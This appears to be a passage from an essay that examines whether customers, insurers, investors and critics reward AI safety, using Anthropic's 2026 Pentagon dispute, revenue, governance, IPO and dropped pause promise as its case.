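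Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025, shortly after Amazon's cloud business did. Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers of AI for sensitive uses, so having it can help a supplier win business. But each company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and the standard sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. The standard resembles the chemical industry's audits of procedures in this respect. It is closer to the second row of the table than the first, though a company with no procedures would have to do some real work to pass.

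Surveys suggest that buyers care about safety in some sense. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked 600 American managers who buy information technology what would make their companies switch to another AI model. Security and safety came first, at 46 percent, just ahead of price at 44 and performance at 42. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in this result. The survey also combined security, which protects the customer, with safety, which may not protect them. And managers can tell a researcher that they value safety without having to act on it.

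Experiments with real purchases are more convincing, although the best ones concern other products. In 2011 Janice Tsai and three colleagues published an experiment in which people bought items online for about $15 each. Buyers paid about 60 cents more to protect their own privacy, but only when the search results showed how well each shop protected it.

Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put a Fair Trade label on two popular coffees in 26 American grocery shops and compared sales with those under a neutral label. The Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10 percent. When they also raised prices by 8 or 9 percent, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 percent. So some shoppers will pay more to protect strangers. A purchasing department seems less likely to spend its employer's money that way, especially on a safeguard it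 can't see in use.

Insurers could make customers care more about safety by charging extra for a developer's dangerous model or refusing to cover it. The nuclear industry's joint insurer puts this kind of pressure on utilities, but there is little sign of it in AI so far. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents that have passed an audit against its own standard. But since January 2026, American insurers have had ready-made wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary liability policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect anyone's precautions against it.

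Catastrophes would be even harder to insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the worst AI incidents would be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, to cover. An insurer with $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether an accident causes $20 billion of damage or $2 trillion. So it would charge too little for the largest risks and, like a developer, have too little reason to prevent them.

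### The customer that objected to restrictions

In the clearest case of a large customer reacting to Anthropic's rules, the customer wanted fewer of them. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In a later dispute, the government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

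In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier's products out of military systems and discourage defence contractors from using them. A military customer can understandably object when a supplier decides which lawful missions its product may serve, but the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers.

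A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation even if it wins, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. In March, it told a court that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with concerns. But consumers made Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the weekend after the break with the Pentagon, though the publicity may have attracted people who had no opinion about surveillance.

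Sales provide the best available measure of demand, and they grew very fast after February. The figures come from Rijo's report on the amended filing, with the first quarter of 2026 calculated from the totals there:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
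| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

These numbers rule out a mass loss of customers, but they can't show whether sales would have grown faster without the designation. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this to other causes, including disappointing models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and problems with data retention in Anthropic's model Fable. Data retention is an example of safety that affects the buyer directly.

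The contract's full value was only about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The designation put much more at risk, and Anthropic still didn't give in. This is good evidence that the company will keep some restrictions when they become expensive. Conviction may not have been the only reason, though, since giving in would also have dismayed some of its staff and customers.

In the same month, Anthropic abandoned its implied promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. But Anthropic kept its restrictions on the Pentagon even though a competitor was ready to take the work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

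The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the promises had different purposes. A company that refuses to help with surveillance stays out of it even if a rival helps instead, but pausing to prevent a catastrophe achieves little if a rival goes on to cause one. There is also a commercial explanation. Anthropic lost one very large customer because of the restrictions, but it could have lost business with all its customers during a long pause.

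### What shareholders can demand

Shareholders in other technology companies have already voted on AI. In several votes in 2023 and 2024, they considered whether to ask for reports on how a company used the technology or on the misinformation it might spread:

| Company | Date of vote | Subject of the requested report | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | misinformation | 21% |
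| Apple | February 2024 | use of AI and ethical guidelines | 38% |
| Meta | May 2024 | misinformation | 17% |
| Netflix | June 2024 | use of AI and ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | June 2024 | misinformation | 18% |

None of these proposals passed, and the companies could have ignored them even if they had passed. But 43 percent is a lot of support for a proposal that management opposes. Support was lower at Meta and Alphabet partly because their founders held most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. If everyone voted and he voted against, the 17 percent in favour was more than two fifths of the remaining votes. Alphabet's founders held about 51 percent, so on the same assumptions more than a third of the other shareholders' votes were in favour.

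Investors were asking about false information, jobs and ethics. A federation of trade unions proposed the Apple and Netflix reports, citing worries about workers as one reason. The five proposals were for disclosure, which places little burden on a company, and none was for limiting catastrophic risk. A proposal to delay a profitable model would probably have received far fewer votes.

Anthropic's shareholders have even less power to insist. Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, so they could defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supported it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

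This arrangement protects Anthropic's safety policy from investors who want higher profits, but it also protects the founders from investors who want a stricter policy. PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 before the filing but thought the details could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. It wanted to know whether the founders would have control and what would happen to the trust. An investor can care about those questions without having a view on whether AI is dangerous.

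Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to sacrifice some profit but does little to force them to. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. He says Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk, but the offer was so high that their duty to shareholders obliged them to accept. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse.

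However, members of the public couldn't sue to enforce the balance if Anthropic neglected them. Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders with a large enough stake. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the price of its first sale. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when benefiting the public becomes costly.

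### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

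The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart. They also included people who normally oppose one another, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The total had passed 1,000 by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

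A few signatories had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has advised xAI on safety. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they can't explain why so many mathematicians, lawyers and philosophers signed.

The charge about racing is the best supported, because Anthropic describes AI that improves AI as essential to its business in its filing. Its usual defence is that less careful companies would build the same thing anyway. This may be true, but any company in a race can say it, so outsiders can't use it to tell a reluctant competitor from an eager one.

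The charge about weaker pledges is also true, though "quietly" is the wrong word for the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The company's main answer is the one Kaplan had already given.

The complaint about lobbying is harder to assess. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation that serves its interests, while the center says in its announcement that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. A company could do both, such as by supporting a bill once legislators had removed the parts it disliked. Anthropic did ask for changes to California's SB 1047. But it also supported SB 53, which spares many smaller competitors, and that is hard to reconcile with a wish to burden newcomers.

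The statement had no visible effect on the share sale. On the day it appeared, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed the next day at just over $97, up 17 percent, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

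That is weaker evidence than it looks. Large investors had probably decided what to pay before the statement appeared, and they already knew about the dropped pledge. A 17 percent rise is also ordinary, since American shares have risen by an average of nearly a fifth on their first day of trading since 1980. And nobody could pick out a one percent effect on a day when the price moved by 17 percent, even though one percent of Anthropic's value was about $15 billion, or 75 times the Pentagon contract.

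### The price of a dropped promise

If customers and investors had cared much about the promise to pause, dropping it should have hurt Anthropic's business. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and investors later valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The Pentagon dispute began in the same month that Anthropic dropped the promise, so the effects of the two can't be separated in the sales figures. Still, there is no sign that either did lasting commercial damage. Some investors may have preferred a company that was free to continue.

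The damage was more to Anthropic's credibility with people who follow AI safety closely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She already had a low opinion of its policy, which she says neglected the everyday harms of chatbots. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, lists other commitments that its author believes Anthropic broke and advises potential recruits to treat the company like any other developer in the race. These critics buy very little from Anthropic, but some of the people it wants to hire read them.

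A company that loses credibility gains less from later promises. Suppose a promise is worth 25 to a company if everyone believes it and costs 10 to keep, for a gain of 15. If, after an earlier disappointment, people think there is only a 60 percent chance that the company will keep a new promise, that promise is worth 15 and the gain falls to 5. Below 40 percent, the promise isn't worth making, even for a company that intends to keep it.

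The company that dropped the first promise can also hurt its competitors. If outsiders conclude that AI companies in general abandon their commitments, they will give even a careful competitor less credit for its own. The chemical companies had a similar problem after Bhopal.
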